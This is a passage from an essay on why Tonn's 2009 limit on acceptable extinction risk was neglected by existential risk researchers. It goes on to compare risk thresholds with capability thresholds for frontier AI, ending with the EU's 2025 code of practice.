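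The donors' criteria and grants are documented. The inference that donors ignored Tonn's limit because it could not rank projects is strong, since a fixed limit would not have helped them answer any of their questions. This reason explains less about researchers who had no grants to distribute, although they often depended on people who did.

### Separate journals and different words

Tonn published his limit in a journal for futures studies. Bostrom's 2002 paper appeared in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, which had its roots in transhumanism, and much of the early discussion among effective altruists took place on blogs. Someone who read only that journal and those blogs could easily have missed Tonn's work.

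The two groups also used different words. Jehn and colleagues found their documents by searching for "existential risk" and "global catastrophic risk", terms that Bostrom had introduced or helped to popularise. The title and abstract of Tonn's 2009 paper contain neither term, because he wrote about "human extinction". A search of titles and abstracts would therefore miss the paper, though a full-text search might find it. The only work by Tonn that Beard and Torres cite, a 2013 comparison he wrote with Stiefel, has "existential risks" in its title, which fits this explanation but is weak evidence because it is a single citation.

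The journals stayed somewhat separate as the field grew from about ten documents a year in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. Among the journals that published most often on these subjects, *Futures* appears only in the group of foundational texts, while *AI & Society* appears in the groups on AI and on reasoning about risk. But the AI group shares many references with the foundational group, so people writing about AI did read foundational work and chose to build on other parts of it.

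The separation also weakened over time. By 2018, *Futures* was publishing work by CSER researchers, including a system for classifying global catastrophic risks. Tonn's comparison of methods had appeared in *Risk Analysis*, which also published Kent. If separate journals had been the main obstacle, Tonn's limit should have become more prominent once existential risk researchers began writing for *Futures*. The different readerships are documented, but they probably explain the limit's early neglect better than its continued neglect.

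The abstracts of the 2009 special issue also do not mention AI, but this probably mattered less, because Tonn's limit appeared in a different issue and applies to AI as well as to asteroids. People concerned with AI also borrowed from debates about other dangers. Tegmark named his constant after Compton, and in 2019 Bostrom used the phrase "surprising strangelets" for technologies that carry a hidden risk of devastation. The collider debate therefore remained a familiar example of danger, even though Kent's limits did not become a standard for AI.

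### Probabilities without measurements

Researchers estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction, even though nobody can measure it. They surveyed experts, built simple models with one path to disaster, or reviewed the evidence and gave their own best guess. Beard and Torres trace researchers' willingness to make such estimates to the Bayesian view of probability, on which a probability expresses how strongly someone believes something. On this view, a person can assign a probability to any outcome, however little evidence there is, and revise it later.

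Some arguments used even less evidence about particular hazards. The philosopher John Leslie defended the "doomsday argument", which treats each person as a random sample from everyone who will ever live. Suppose that about 100 billion people have been born so far, and the final total is equally likely to be 200 billion or 100 trillion. The chance of being among the first 100 billion is 1 in 2 if the total is 200 billion, but 1 in 1,000 if it is 100 trillion. Being born this early therefore makes the smaller total 500 times as likely as the larger one. Beard and Torres write that existential risk researchers widely accepted arguments of this kind, while outsiders were generally sceptical.

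Rough guesses can show that a risk exceeds Tonn's limit. In 2003, the astronomer Martin Rees gave civilisation perhaps a 50% chance of surviving the century. Beard and Torres think this figure has little scientific value. But even if the chance that AI causes extinction this century were a billion times smaller than Rees's 50%, the average annual risk would be 5 × 10^-12, or 500 million times the limit.

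Uncertainty about the risk is therefore a poor explanation for why AI researchers did not use the limit. This uncertainty probably matters more to developers and regulators now, because they have to show that a particular system is safe enough. Few people had to do that in 2009, when AI systems were still weak.

### The charge of ignoring established risk assessment

Cremer and Kemp give a less charitable account of the field. Both worked in it, Cremer at Bostrom's institute in Oxford and Kemp at CSER. They call its dominant view the "techno-utopian approach" and trace it to three beliefs: transhumanism; total utilitarianism, which holds that adding happy lives makes the world better; and strong longtermism, which holds that people should, at least in some situations, choose whatever they expect to have the best effect on the distant future.

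Cremer and Kemp argue that, among other faults, this approach "fails to incorporate insights from risk assessment in relevant fields". If they are right, the neglect of Tonn could be part of a wider habit of not drawing on other disciplines. Applying their criticism to Tonn is an inference, since it concerns the field's methods in general.

The alternatives they mention help show what they thought was missing. Liu and colleagues divided a risk into a hazard, a vulnerability and an exposure, an idea they took from disaster studies. Beard and Torres illustrate these with a huge volcanic eruption. The eruption is the hazard, the failure of agriculture that would kill people is the vulnerability, and the worldwide loss of sunlight that connects the two is the exposure. An assessor using this framework might find that storing food would save more people than studying volcanoes.

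Even an assessor who understood every link between an eruption and extinction could not use this division of risk to decide how much risk to accept. Cremer and Kemp's charge therefore explains the neglect of the 2009 special issue better than the neglect of Tonn's limit. Tonn and MacGregor's scenario, in which survivors of one disaster are too weak to cope with the next, has much in common with the work on vulnerability that Cremer and Kemp wanted more of.

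Defenders of the field can answer that established methods rely on records of past failures, and nobody has such records for extinction or for AI more capable than people. The criticism is also fairer for the field's first decade than for its second, when some research did borrow from other fields. In 2020, for example, Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg used public policy analysis to divide protection against extinction into prevention, response and resilience. For a dangerous epidemic, these could mean preventing it, stopping a local outbreak from spreading, or making sure that some people survive if it spreads everywhere.

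Some of the borrowed ideas involved thresholds. In 2014, Baum and the earth system modeller Itsuki Handoh combined research on global catastrophes with the idea of planetary boundaries, which are limits on environmental change. They asked how much change people could adapt to before the harm became abrupt or irreversible. Their threshold is the point at which a society is likely to lose its ability to cope, whereas Tonn's is the highest probability of extinction that people should tolerate. A society could be far from Baum and Handoh's threshold today and still exceed Tonn's, because even a tiny chance of crossing the former would be too high.

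Cremer and Kemp also object that the dominant approach reflects the values of a small and unusual group. They cite a survey in which only 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. This suggests that obligations such as Tonn's might have appealed to philosophers unpersuaded by Bostrom's calculations, though these philosophers might equally have accepted the obligations and rejected the figure of 10^-20.

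Cremer and Kemp want the public to have a larger part in these judgements, through surveys and organised deliberation. Tonn's method meets this demand no better than Bostrom's, since Tonn chose the criteria himself. A public assembly could start from his three obligations and reach a very different limit.

### How limits reached AI safety

As AI systems became more capable, developers had to decide whether each new system was safe enough to release. A risk limit suits this yes-or-no decision better than it suits a donor's choice between causes. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), by Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, discusses how such limits could work for the most advanced systems. It draws on industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where regulators already limit the probability of serious accidents. This approach is closer to Kent's method than to Tonn's.

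Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung distinguished a limit on risk from a capability threshold, which is a level of dangerous ability that triggers safeguards. For example, a developer might require stronger security for any system that can substantially help someone with basic training make a biological weapon. Such a threshold describes what the system can do but not how likely an attack is, which also depends on how many people would attempt one, whether they can get the materials and how well other defences work.

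A developer can use a risk threshold to set a capability threshold. Suppose a regulator allows an AI system to raise the annual chance of a deadly man-made epidemic by at most 1 in 10,000, and a hundred people a year would use the system to try to cause one. The system may then raise each person's chance of success by at most about 1 in a million. The developer would have to judge which abilities could raise that chance by more, and set the capability threshold below them.

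Even this limit is too strict to verify by direct trials. If a thousand volunteers attempted a harmless version of the task and all failed, the developer could be 95% confident only that the chance of success was below about 0.3%. To show that it was below one in a million, about three million volunteers would all have to fail. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung therefore recommended that companies use risk limits to help set capability thresholds, but base their decisions mainly on those thresholds until risk estimates become more reliable.

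Tonn's limit would be much harder to translate. If such an epidemic had a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone, the system could raise each of the hundred users' chances of success by at most 10^-19 to keep the added annual risk of extinction within 10^-20. No test of ability could distinguish a system that meets this standard from one that exceeds it a trillionfold, so in practice the developer would have to withhold any system that might help at all.

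A capability threshold is easier to test than a limit on risk, but it can hide how much risk a company accepts. Two companies might adopt the same threshold for help with biological weapons but require different safeguards once a system reaches it. If one company's safeguards stop 99% of attempts and the other's stop 90%, the second company's safeguards let through ten times as many. A limit on risk would reveal this difference if someone could estimate the probabilities well enough.

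A company that calculated Tegmark's "Compton constant" would have an estimate of the risk, but it would still have to decide how much risk to accept.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, leaves much of this decision to the developers who sign it. They must state in advance how they will judge whether a severe, large-scale risk is acceptable, using risk levels based on what their models can do. They may add probability estimates, but the code does not set a maximum risk of extinction.
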